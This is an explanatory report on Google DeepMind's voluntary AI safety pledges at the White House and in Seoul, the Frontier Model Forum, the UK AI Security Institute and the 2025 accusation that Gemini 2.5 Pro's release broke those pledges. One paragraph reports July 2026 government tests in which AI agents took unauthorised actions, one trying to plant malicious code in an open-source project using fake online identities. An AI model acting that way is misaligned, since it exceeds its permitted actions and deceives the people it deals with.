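# Google DeepMind's voluntary AI safety commitments and the 2025 accusation by UK parliamentarians that it broke them

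## What is a voluntary AI safety commitment, and who at Google makes one?

A voluntary AI safety commitment is a public promise by a company about how it will test its AI models, report on them or hold them back. No court or regulator can enforce the promise as such. Google has made several. In July 2023 it joined six other companies in making eight promises at the White House, and in May 2024 it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit that Britain and South Korea hosted in Seoul. In August 2025, 60 UK parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, of breaking the Seoul commitments when it released the model Gemini 2.5 Pro (Nolan, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, 2025). A spokesperson for the laboratory said it was keeping those commitments.

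### Frontier models, and why governments want to see them early

The Seoul commitments concern frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability when they are released. RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, defines them in much the same way (RUSI, 2026). It adds that they are typically large language models, which learn from huge quantities of text to produce text and code, and gives GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as examples.

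Because the definition is relative, whether a model counts as frontier depends on what else is on the market. Gemini 2.5 Pro was plainly a frontier model in March 2025, when Google advertised that it led competitors by "meaningful margins". GPT-4.1 is a less clear case. OpenAI said in 2025 that it would not publish a safety report for the model because it was "not a frontier model". OpenAI's own o3 and o4-mini did better on many benchmarks, so this may well have been right. But a company that decides which of its models are frontier models also partly decides which models its commitments cover.

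Governments care about these models because one system can serve many purposes, including some its developer never intended. A model that can find and repair a flaw in a hospital's software can probably also find it for an attacker. The UK government's *AI Security Institute* (2025) factsheet lists cyber security, help with biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and influence over people among the areas that British government testers examine. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a cross-party group of MPs, cites a warning from the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, that rogue actors have taken an interest in using AI for attack methods and biological weapons.

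Tests in July 2026 gave a more concrete idea of what officials might find. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that over 122 runs, testers recorded 19 actions they had not authorized, 17 by agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. (An agent is a model that carries out tasks with software tools instead of only answering questions.) In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and created false online identities to persuade a maintainer to accept it, but the attempt failed. The testers had allowed internet access and disabled some of the developers' safeguards to measure the most the models could do, so 19 in 122 is not a rate for ordinary customers.

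Having such findings before release matters most for open-weight models, because their developers publish the internal parameters for anyone to copy and cannot recall the copies. Google keeps its Gemini models' parameters private and can change or withdraw a model after launch, so advance warning matters less. It still has some value, because someone who intends harm can start using a model the day it launches.

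### Model cards and safety reports

A model card is a document that a developer publishes with a model to describe its abilities, limits and safety tests. It is usually short, and the one Google published for Gemini 2.5 Pro in April 2025 was six pages long. A safety report is longer and gives the results of tests for severe risks. A good one describes which dangerous abilities the testers looked for, how they tested for them, how the model performed and what result would have counted as a warning. An outsider might learn from a model card that a company had tested whether its model could help someone make biological weapons, but would need the safety report to judge whether the tests were any good.

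Writers on the subject often conflate the two. PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a page by the activist group that published the parliamentarians' letter, uses "safety report" to explain "model card". Nolan's headline refers to a delayed safety report, while the article refers to a delayed model card, a missing "system card" and a later "technical report". This causes confusion about dates. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025, published the model card on 16 April and, by Nolan's account, appears to have provided a longer report in late June. A writer could therefore call the safety report three weeks late or three months late, depending on which document they mean.

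### Alphabet, Google and Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind is a unit of Google that combines two AI research groups, DeepMind and Google Brain. DeepMind, the older of the two, began in 2010 as an independent British company, and Google bought it in 2014. Google Brain was Google's own research group, headquartered in the United States. The Next Web described an internal rivalry between them. Sundar Pichai, chief executive of both Google and its parent company, Alphabet (Alba and Love, *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*, 2023), announced their merger on 20 April 2023. Executives from both groups joined the leadership team, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google merges its DeepMind and Google Brain AI research groups* (2023). Demis Hassabis, who had co-founded DeepMind and run it since the purchase, became head of the combined unit and told employees about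 the merger in a message that Google DeepMind (2023) published the same day.

Google signed the Seoul commitments as a company, and no executive signed by name. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* counted it among the 16 companies that signed at the outset, and the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) page shows that more organisations had joined by February 2025. Strictly, then, only Google as a whole can keep or break the commitments, and "Google DeepMind broke its commitments" is shorthand for a claim about Google.

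Calling them Google DeepMind's commitments is still reasonable shorthand. Google DeepMind develops the Gemini models, so its staff do much of the testing that the commitments describe. The merger that formed the laboratory came three months before Google signed the White House commitments and more than a year before it signed the Seoul ones. When the parliamentarians wrote to complain, the laboratory's spokesperson told Nolan that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including the Seoul ones.

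Geography probably plays a part as well. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee observes that firms with headquarters in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models. Google is one of those firms, but its AI laboratory is based in London, and the laboratory's chief executive has advised the British government on AI. That makes it the nearest leading developer for a member of the House of Lords with a complaint about AI safety. Google DeepMind does not make every decision about a launch, however. According to PauseAI, Google's head of product for Gemini explained the absence of a model card to reporters in April 2025 by saying that the company considered the release "experimental".

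### The UK AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is the British government body that tests frontier AI models. The government set it up as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the month Bletchley Park hosted the first international AI safety summit. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, changed the name on 14 February 2025. The UK government's press release *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* says the new name reflects a focus on weapons, cyber-attacks and crime, and rules out work on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle also said that the institute's work would not change. The institute reports funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, which is a lot for a government body of this kind.

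Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, write that the institute has no legal power to compel companies to share their models and relies on their goodwill. The MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee make the same point and add that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute will see a new model before release or hear about incidents, or that a company will act when its own safety assessment differs from the public one.

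Members of both Houses of Parliament have pressed ministers on this, without much result. In October 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked whether the institute would gain binding regulatory functions. Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) reproduces the full reply from Baroness Lloyd of Effra, who said for the government that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use and promised no new functions. In January 2026 an MP asked what the government could do to delay or prohibit a model's release if the institute found that it posed a serious risk of helping people to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) contains the reply from Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, who cited legislation on chemical and biological incidents and the Procurement Act 2023, which can keep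 risky suppliers out of public-sector contracts. Neither allows the government to stop a company from releasing a model to the public. In October 2026 Narayan was still appealing to developers, saying in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system."

In practice, the large developers do give the institute access to their models. It had tested more than 30 models by October 2025, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and in July 2026 Narayan told Parliament that the institute had early access to recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. When an MP asked which other companies had given the institute the same early access that Google DeepMind gave it for Gemini 3, the minister declined to provide "a running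 commentary", as Parallel Parliament records. The public must therefore usually rely on the company to disclose whether the institute tested a particular model, which is why the parliamentarians put so much emphasis on Google's silence about who had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Pledges, laws, contracts and company policies

If a company states, "When we release a frontier model, we will publish the results of its safety tests," and then releases a model without publishing any results, the consequences depend on where that statement appears.

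A company has no choice about accepting a safety requirement set by statute, and a public authority can ask a court for a penalty or an order. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) comes closest to an example. A statute still has to be implemented, however, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) was still examining California's choices about how to do so a year after the act passed.

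A promise in a contract binds the company to the other party, which can sue for its losses or, in some cases, ask a court to order the company to keep the promise. Members of the public generally cannot do either. A government that buys AI services could obtain the promise this way, but it would have the remedies of a customer.

A company can also write a commitment into its own policy. Google DeepMind's policy for severe risks is the Frontier Safety Framework. The company writes and interprets such a policy, and may change it. Managers and the board are primarily responsible for dealing with a breach, although employees and outsiders can object.

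A voluntary commitment like those made in Seoul has about as much legal force as a company policy, but it differs politically. The company makes the promise before governments and alongside its rivals, in a shared text that it cannot quietly revise on its own. The usual penalty for a breach is embarrassment. In May 2024, Wired-Gov reported, a House of Commons committee proposed that the next government name developers that had refused early access to their models, contrary to what the committee regarded as an agreement at Bletchley Park, and publish their reasons. The 2025 letter to Google DeepMind applied the same kind of public pressure.

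The words "as such" in the definition of a voluntary commitment matter because, in the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that deceives consumers, and a false public promise may be evidence of deception. But the commission would have to prove that the company misled consumers in a way that mattered to them, which is harder than proving that a model card was late.

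Voluntary pledges have still achieved something. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit UK AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through pre-release testing, using access that companies were free to refuse. Governments also continue to use voluntary arrangements. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes a US executive order of June 2026 that provides for a "voluntary" government preview of certain models. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls a new voluntary document from the White House and some of the leading AI companies a positive step in many ways.

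British ministers have begun to move towards compulsory AI safety measures. In October 2026 they proposed a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, interprets it as a broad power to inspect AI companies, require tests and sanction those that refuse. Smith opposes the clause, partly because Britain depends on American and Chinese models and strict rules may delay their arrival. The bill was not yet law at the start of December. *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (Business Quarter, 2026) gives 7 December as the date of its return to the House of Lords.

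### Dates

- 21 July 2023: Google and six other companies make eight promises at the White House.
- July 2023: Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI found the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.
- November 2023: Britain hosts the Bletchley Park summit and sets up the AI Safety Institute.
- 21 May 2024: The UK government publishes the Seoul commitments, with Google among the signatories.
- 14 February 2025: The AI Safety Institute becomes the AI Security Institute.
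- 25 March 2025: Google opens Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public as an "experimental" release.
- 16 April 2025: Google publishes a model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro.
- 28 April 2025: Google adds a mention of external testers to the card, without naming them.
- Late June 2025: A longer report on Gemini 2.5 Pro appears.
- August 2025: Sixty UK parliamentarians accuse Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments.
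- September 2025: California enacts SB 53.
- June 2026: A US executive order provides for voluntary government previews of certain models.
- July 2026: UK AISI records unsanctioned actions by AI agents during cyber tests.
- October 2026: British ministers propose powers over AI developers in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill.
- By mid-October 2026: The White House and several AI companies release a joint voluntary commitment.
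- 18 November 2026: A Commons committee lists ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety.
- 7 December 2026: The House of Lords is due to take up the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill again.

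## What did Google promise at the White House in 2023, and what is the Frontier Model Forum?

On 21 July 2023 President Biden's administration announced that it had secured voluntary commitments on AI from seven companies, which the American National Standards Institute's *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust* (2023) lists as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The commitments are set out in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), a short document that calls them "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations". In an accompanying fact sheet, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, the White House promised an executive order and work on bipartisan legislation. The commitments were written as a stopgap until the law caught up.

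### The eight commitments

The wording of five of the eight commitments limits them to models "within scope", a phrase that turns out to need some interpretation.

| No. | What each company promised | Only for models in scope? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Have staff and outsiders try to make its models misbehave | Yes |
| 2 | Share safety information with companies and governments, through a forum or similar body | No |
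| 3 | Protect unreleased models from hackers and insiders | Yes |
| 4 | Reward outsiders who find and report flaws | Yes |
| 5 | Help users recognise AI-generated sound and images | Yes |
| 6 | Publish a report on each significant new model | Yes |
| 7 | Prioritise research on societal risks, such as bias and loss of privacy | No |
| 8 | Develop AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer | No |

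Some of these commitments are almost impossible to break. Google would surely have kept applying AI to medicine without the eighth, and the seventh doesn't specify how much research a company must do or by when. The third is more specific. A company must limit access to a model's weights (its internal parameters) to staff whose jobs require it, and must run a programme to detect insider threats, but outsiders can hardly check whether it does.

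The fifth commitment is easier to check, because the companies also promised tools to determine whether their systems had produced a particular piece of content. The watermark need not identify the user, and obviously artificial content, such as the default voice of an AI assistant, does not need one.

The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly concerns the first commitment, on outside testing, and the sixth, on publication. The Frontier Model Forum fulfils the second, and may exist because of it.

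### Testing inside and outside the company

The first commitment is about red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system cause harm or ignore its safeguards. The companies promised a detailed programme of it for "all major public releases of new models within scope". They undertook to pay particular attention to five things:

- whether a system makes biological, chemical or radiological weapons easier to develop;
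- whether it helps people find or exploit flaws in software;
- what it can do when connected to other systems and tools, including physical machinery;
- whether it can copy itself;
- societal risks such as bias and discrimination.

Google could keep this promise without showing its models to any government. The companies agreed to draw on "independent domain experts", which would cover a hired biologist or a security firm, and in July 2023 neither Britain nor the United States had set up an institute to test frontier models. The companies did not agree to name their outside testers, but they did agree to disclose their red-teaming and safety procedures in their public reports, so a reader should at least be able to learn how the testing worked.

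The commitment's wording sets no deadline for the tests. The word "before" comes from the introduction, where the White House described a duty to make sure that products are safe before the public gets them, and included internal and external testing in that duty. The sixth commitment weakens any argument that the missing deadline lets a company test a model after launch. It describes adversarial testing as a way to evaluate a model's "fitness for deployment", which makes little sense once people are already using the model.

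### Public reports on new models

Under the sixth commitment, Google promised to publish a report on every significant new public release within scope. The report should include the company's safety evaluations, any limitations that affect what people should use the model for, the model's effects on societal risks such as fairness, and the results of adversarial testing. Google need only disclose as much about dangerous capabilities as it responsibly can. This exception is reasonable, since a detailed account of how a model helped testers with a pathogen might help someone else with one, but Google decides what the exception covers.

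The companies did not agree on a format or length. A six-page model card could satisfy the commitment, but only if it contained all four kinds of information, including the adversarial tests.

The companies also did not agree on a deadline, which is probably the most important omission. There are two arguments that a report is due at launch anyway. First, in its introduction, the White House counts publishing test results as part of making sure that a product is safe before release. Second, the companies acknowledged in the first line of the commitment that users should understand the known capabilities and limitations of the systems they use, and users cannot learn these from a report that has not been published.

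The argument from users' understanding seems the better of the two, but it gives only a vague standard. A report published a year after launch would plainly defeat the purpose, while people can reasonably disagree about whether an undated promise allows a company to leave users uninformed for three weeks. They can also disagree about which releases are "significant" or public, because nobody defined either term. A company could therefore argue that the promise does not yet apply to a release it labels a preview or an experiment.

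### Which models, and for how long?

Where the commitments mention particular models, they apply only to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The White House's examples of frontier models at the time were OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2, Amazon's Titan and, for images, OpenAI's DALL-E 2. So Google did not have to report on PaLM 2 or anything else it was already selling.

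How the commitment applies to later models is less clear, because "current" could refer to July 2023 or to the date of each new release. Suppose a company releases a model in 2026 that is far better than GPT-4 but slightly worse than a rival's latest. The company would have to publish a report if "current" means July 2023, but not if it means the release date. Under the second reading, a company that always came second would never have to publish one.

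The fixed reading fits the text better, because the White House explained the rule by reference to "currently released models" and then named them, which would be an odd way to describe a moving threshold. Small, cheap models now outperform GPT-4, so a fixed threshold could cover a great many models, but limiting the rule to "major" or "significant" releases reduces much of this problem. The choice of reading matters less for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google advertised as ahead of its competitors, than for a model in the middle of the field. Under either reading, someone still has to decide what makes one model "overall more powerful" than another, because the text doesn't define how to measure it.

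The White House seems to have noticed that its rule suited only the leading developers. In September 2023 it announced eight more signatories: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability (*Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). Few of these had any prospect of beating GPT-4, so the July rule would have required almost nothing of them. According to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), officials changed the comparison for this second round to each company's own most advanced model. The new rule is easier to apply and stricter for companies that trail their rivals, but Google had signed the July version.

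Under the clause on duration, the companies "intend" to keep their promises until regulations on "substantially the same issues" take effect. The promises have no fixed end date and are not tied to the president who asked for them. But an intention is weaker than an undertaking, and the clause does not specify whose regulations would count. The White House was writing about American law, which suggests federal rules. A state law such as California's SB 53 might end all the commitments, only those on the issues it covers, or none, depending on how the clause is interpreted.

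### How the Forum answered the promise to share information

In the second commitment, Google agreed to "establish or join a forum or mechanism" for developing shared safety standards. The White House said such a body could also share information about new capabilities and threats, including attempts to get round safeguards. On 26 July 2023, five days after the commitment, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI announced that they were founding the Frontier Model Forum (Anthropic, 2023).

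The founders did not mention the White House commitments in their joint announcement, which Google reproduced in *Frontier Model Forum*. But one of the Forum's four aims was to support applications of AI to "climate change mitigation and adaptation, early cancer detection and prevention, and combating cyber threats", which are the examples in the eighth commitment, in the same order. The other aims were to advance safety research, identify good practice, and share knowledge about risks with policymakers, academics, civil society and other companies. For its first year, the Forum planned a public library of tests for frontier models and "trusted, secure mechanisms" for exchanging information with companies and governments.

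Amazon and Meta joined later. The Forum had six members by June 2026, when its executive director described its work to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives (Meserole (2026), in *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). Inflection was the only company from the July 2023 announcement that was not a member. Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI were not members either.

To join the Forum, a company must show that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. According to a 2024 version of the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page, it must also publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing the risks of its models, and give evidence of safety reviews that could delay or suspend a launch. It must support outside evaluations, take part in the Forum's activities and help to pay for them for at least three years. These conditions are sensible, and a company that met them would have gone some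 way towards keeping its White House promises, but the page does not provide for checking on members after they join.

The Forum has also relaxed its definition of a frontier model. In 2023 it required a model to exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing ones, much as the White House did. Now, according to the Forum's *Our mission* page, a general-purpose model qualifies if it outperforms all others that have been in wide deployment for at least 12 months. A model released in March 2025 would therefore qualify if it outperformed those in wide use since March 2024, even if several newer models were better. The Forum uses the definition only to decide who can be a member, but it shows that Google and its competitors were able to agree on a workable test of what is at the frontier, which the White House text lacks.

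### What the Forum has done

The Forum did not have an information-sharing agreement until 28 March 2025, 20 months after its launch. All of its members signed it. Competitors that exchange information can run into antitrust law, and the Forum had spent the previous year working out legal protections and deciding what the agreement should cover. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* sets out three categories:

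- weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards;
- threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it;
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with weapons of mass destruction, cyber-attacks or autonomous action by a model.

Before the agreement, the Forum had helped notify researchers at other companies when Anthropic published several jailbreaks. In its February 2026 *Progress Update*, the Forum reported that members had shared vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. It had also used the arrangement to develop guidance on biology and cyber security prompts that could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. This sharing sounds useful because a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on another's. But the Forum did not state how many items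 members had exchanged or identify a model that had become safer as a result, so the evidence for the benefit is its own assurance.

The agreement covers only part of Google's White House promise to work towards sharing information "among companies and governments", because governments are not parties to it. The Forum wrote in February 2026 that it would set up further channels for industry and governments "as needed", and that it planned to try sharing with other frontier developers first. Meserole told Congress that many developers had their own voluntary arrangements with the US government, including with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests frontier models. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) said in an issue brief on incident reporting that such exchanges could be informal and depend on mutual agreement about what is useful to share. A company can therefore keep an unwelcome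 finding from officials without breaking the agreement.

The members signed the agreement three days after Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public. Because the exchange is confidential, outsiders cannot find out whether Google told its rivals about that model's dangerous capabilities weeks before it published a model card, or told them nothing.

The Forum also pays for research through its AI Safety Fund. Meserole said the Forum had allocated more than $10 million to security research and evaluations in nearly three years, a total that presumably includes the fund's grants. That is a significant sum for independent researchers, but it is small compared with the UK AI Security Institute's yearly funding and very small compared with the resources of the Forum's six members.

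The Frontier Model Forum's publications are mostly technical. In February 2025 it issued a brief on thresholds for safety frameworks, which are company policies such as Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, and in March it issued another on how to report tests for biological risks. By 2026 it had added a nuclear workstream to its earlier ones on biology, cyber security, the security of AI systems and safety frameworks. This work gives companies a common vocabulary and may make their safety reports easier to compare, but it does not oblige them to publish any.

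From the start, some people worried that the Forum would help industry write its own rules. Confino (2023), reporting for *Fortune* on the day of the launch, quoted an interviewee named Fagan, who thought that preventing undue influence was the job of policymakers, not the Forum. The Forum has a policy against lobbying, and Meserole told the subcommittee that the testimony would not advocate specific measures. But Meserole also advised policymakers to build on existing information channels instead of creating new ones, and asked for clearer guidance on antitrust and export control law. In March 2025, the Forum responded to the government's request for comments on a national AI plan. This may not count as lobbying, but the Forum does give policy advice, and that advice tends to suit its members.

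### What the Forum cannot do

If Google broke one of its White House promises, the Forum could do very little. The White House did not ask the companies to give their forum power to monitor them, and the companies did not offer to. The Forum's published mission and membership criteria do not provide for fines, suspensions or a complaints procedure. Its operating board is made up of representatives of its members, including Google, and members' fees fund its work.

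The information-sharing agreement might penalize a company that withholds what it should share, but the Forum has not published the full text. A commenter in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, a discussion on GreaterWrong, made this point and could not tell how the Forum would enforce the agreement, "if at all". The commenter was glad that the Forum existed, because laboratories may be willing to tell each other things that they would never publish.

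The other members could presumably ask Google to leave, but they would lose its fees and information, and would probably hesitate to set a precedent that could later be applied to them. Antitrust law may also be an obstacle, since competitors who jointly punished one of their own would invite questions about their motives. The Forum is therefore a poor place to take a complaint, though a reasonable one for exchanging warnings. Stan (2026) reported in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that by September 2026 three of the Forum's members were planning a separate standards body.

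### From Biden's commitments to Trump's accord

The Biden administration took some of the further steps it had promised in July 2023. On 30 October 2023 the president signed an executive order that required developers of the largest models to give the government the results of their safety tests. On the same day the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, published a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The code is voluntary, like the White House commitments, and covers much of the same ground, including testing, public reporting and information-sharing. Congress did not pass a general law on AI safety.

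President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. This did not cancel the voluntary commitments, because the companies had made them independently of the order. Neither Google nor the new administration appears to have said whether they still applied. By their own terms they should, because no federal regulation has replaced them. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* still measured companies against them in August 2025. But the officials who had asked for the commitments had left, and their successors showed little interest in holding anyone to them.

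Google then made a new set of promises at the same address. On 29 September 2026 Sundar Pichai signed a voluntary accord with Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, reported for the Associated Press. Its title is the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. It has four steps:

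- The company sets up internal controls to monitor its models during training and deployment, covering cyber security and biological and chemical threats among other things, and to stop them from hacking into systems (Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development*).
- An internal team makes sure that the controls work.
- An independent external auditor assesses whether they work.
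- A committee of the company's board reviews the reports of the internal and external auditors.

The accord's external auditor is an improvement on the 2023 promises, which included outside red-teaming but no outside check on the companies' own procedures. The accord also covers training, whereas the 2023 promises on testing and reporting applied to public releases. But it seems to require less public disclosure than the 2023 promises did. According to press accounts, the auditors' findings go to the board, and none of the four steps requires a company to tell the public anything. A signatory could therefore comply fully and still release a model without a safety report.

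Trump called the accord "morally binding" and mentioned a committee of about ten people to oversee it. Duball noted in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House had announced no means of enforcement. Rugaber and colleagues observed that the companies were already taking some of the measures or had previously committed to them. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society, told reporters that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks.

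The two documents also differ on the need for new laws. In 2023 the White House wrote that managing the risks of AI "will require new laws, rules, oversight, and enforcement". The signatories of the 2026 accord wrote only that, over time, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations".

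## What did Google promise in Seoul in 2024?

Google signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced on 21 May 2024, the first day of the AI Seoul Summit. They went further than the White House commitments of ten months earlier in one important respect, because Google agreed to decide in advance how much risk from a model would be intolerable and to hold back any model whose risks it could not keep below that limit. Nolan dated the summit to February 2024, perhaps confusing it with the Paris summit of February 2025. An earlier article, Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025), gives the correct month.

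Four more companies joined the original 16 on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit: the chip designer Nvidia, the Californian start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.ai (MLex (2025)). That brought the total to 20, and the UK government's page lists no additions since.

The commitments list the company only as "Google". The UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), lists it as "Google / Google DeepMind" and includes a comment on the company's behalf from Tom Lue, Google DeepMind's general counsel. Lue expected the commitments to help establish best practices among leading developers.

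### The introduction and the three outcomes

The UK government's text has an introduction and eight numbered commitments, grouped under three outcomes. Commitments I to V cover managing risk, VI covers accountability inside the company, and VII and VIII cover transparency.

In the introduction, each company promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, in France. The introduction also lists eight "current best practices" that the companies affirmed. These are the eight White House commitments, shortened and in the same order. One is to report publicly on a model's capabilities, limitations, and appropriate and inappropriate uses. Journalists who write that Google promised in Seoul to "publicly report" on its models are quoting this list, not a numbered commitment. The Seoul version is vaguer than the White House one because it leaves out the results of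 adversarial testing, but it applies to every frontier model and not only to "significant" releases.

The definitions at the end of the text limit the commitments to models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", which leaves out a model that is clearly behind its rivals. Under the same definitions, a company's "home government" is that of the country where it has its headquarters, which for Google is the United States, not Britain.

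### Commitment I: assessing risks before release

Commitment I is the only one with a duty tied to a model's release. Google promised to assess the risks of a frontier model before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. The assessment should cover what the model can do, the context in which people will use it, and how well its safeguards reduce the risks of foreseeable use and misuse.

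Commitment I does not require the company to publish anything. A company that finished its assessment the day before a launch and released the results a month later would have complied with the commitment's wording, which may be why PauseAI accuses Google of violating only its "spirit".

The commitment on outside testing is weaker. The companies agreed that they "should" consider results from internal and external evaluations "as appropriate", such as those by independent third parties, their home governments, and other bodies those governments deem appropriate. On a lenient reading, a company should consider whatever outside results it has, so one that commissioned no outside tests may have nothing to consider. On a stricter reading, a company should obtain outside results unless it has a good reason not to.

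The introduction gives the stricter reading some support, because it lists external red-teaming among the best practices without the qualifier "as appropriate". But Google could meet that standard by hiring outside experts, as it could under the White House promise on red-teaming. Neither reading requires Google to give a model to UK AISI, which commitment I would cover only as an independent evaluator or as a body that the US government had approved. PauseAI quotes the passage with an ellipsis in place of "internal and", which makes the passage look more like a duty to use outsiders than it is.

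### Commitments II to VI: setting limits and keeping to them

The next five commitments describe what a company's safety framework should contain and how the company should run it.

- **II.** The company sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately reduced, explains how it chose them and gives examples. It also monitors how close its models are to crossing them.
- **III.** It explains how it will keep risks within the thresholds, for example by changing a model's behaviour or by protecting unreleased weights from theft.
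- **IV.** It sets out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold. In the extreme case, if no safeguard can bring the risk back down, it will "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".
- **V.** It keeps investing in its ability to do all this, and takes account of new science and international standards.
- **VI.** It keeps commitments I to V by assigning people, responsibilities and enough resources to the work, and by reviewing its internal rules.

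Commitment IV is the boldest promise, and the White House commitments contain nothing like it. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international scientific report on AI safety, singled it out for praise in the press release. But how much it restricts a company depends on commitment II, under which the company chooses the threshold, with input from its home government only "as appropriate", and then decides whether its own model has crossed it. A company could therefore always comply with commitment IV by setting its thresholds high enough.

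### Commitment VII: public transparency, with exceptions

Under commitment VII, Google promised "public transparency on the implementation" of the first six commitments. It's not obvious whether this requires a report on each model. The heading above it refers to companies' "approaches" to safety, which suggests that a published framework might be enough. But commitment I is a promise to assess every frontier model, and a company can hardly be transparent about how it implemented that promise without disclosing something about each assessment. The second argument seems stronger to me, though it does not settle how much the company must disclose.

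The exceptions cover disclosures that would increase risk, or that would reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. They apply only "insofar as" disclosure would have those effects, so a company can cut a dangerous passage but can't use it to justify withholding the rest of the report. The exceptions also give little excuse for delay, since a passage that would help an attacker on launch day would usually still help one a month later. As under the White House commitments, Google decides what the exceptions cover, and here that includes weighing its own commercial secrecy against the public's interest in knowing.

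A company should still share information it cannot publish with "trusted actors", including its home government or a body that government appoints, again "as appropriate". Google could do this by sharing the information only with American officials. In *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, Belfield (2025) reads commitments I and VII together and considers what a company should tell outsiders about a model it has not finished training, which the commitments leave open.

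### Commitment VIII: explaining who else took part

Commitment VIII requires a company to explain "how, if at all" outsiders help to assess the risks of its models, whether its safety framework is adequate, and whether it follows that framework. The examples it gives of outsiders are governments, civil society groups, academics and members of the public.

The words "if at all" allow a company to involve nobody, but it would then have to say so, for example by stating that no government tested the model. The commitment also lacks the exceptions in commitment VII. A company that wanted to keep its testers' identities secret would have to argue that those exceptions also apply here, or that it can explain how outsiders took part without identifying them.

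That second argument has some merit, because the companies did not promise to name anyone. But governments come first among the examples, and a reader told only that "third parties" tested a model cannot tell whether a government was among them. As with commitment VII, it is also uncertain whether one general explanation is enough or whether each model needs its own. The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro is largely about these two points.

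### What the text leaves out

The only deadline in the text is for publishing a safety framework. The companies did not specify whether they would report on a model at launch, a month later or at the end of the year.

They did not define deployment either. The word could cover a trial with a few dozen trusted testers or a free public release labelled "experimental", or it could mean only a finished product that customers pay for. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) later defined an "external deployment" as any release to people or organisations outside Google, including general releases to the public. That definition would include an experimental model that anyone could use, but Google published it more than a year after releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro.

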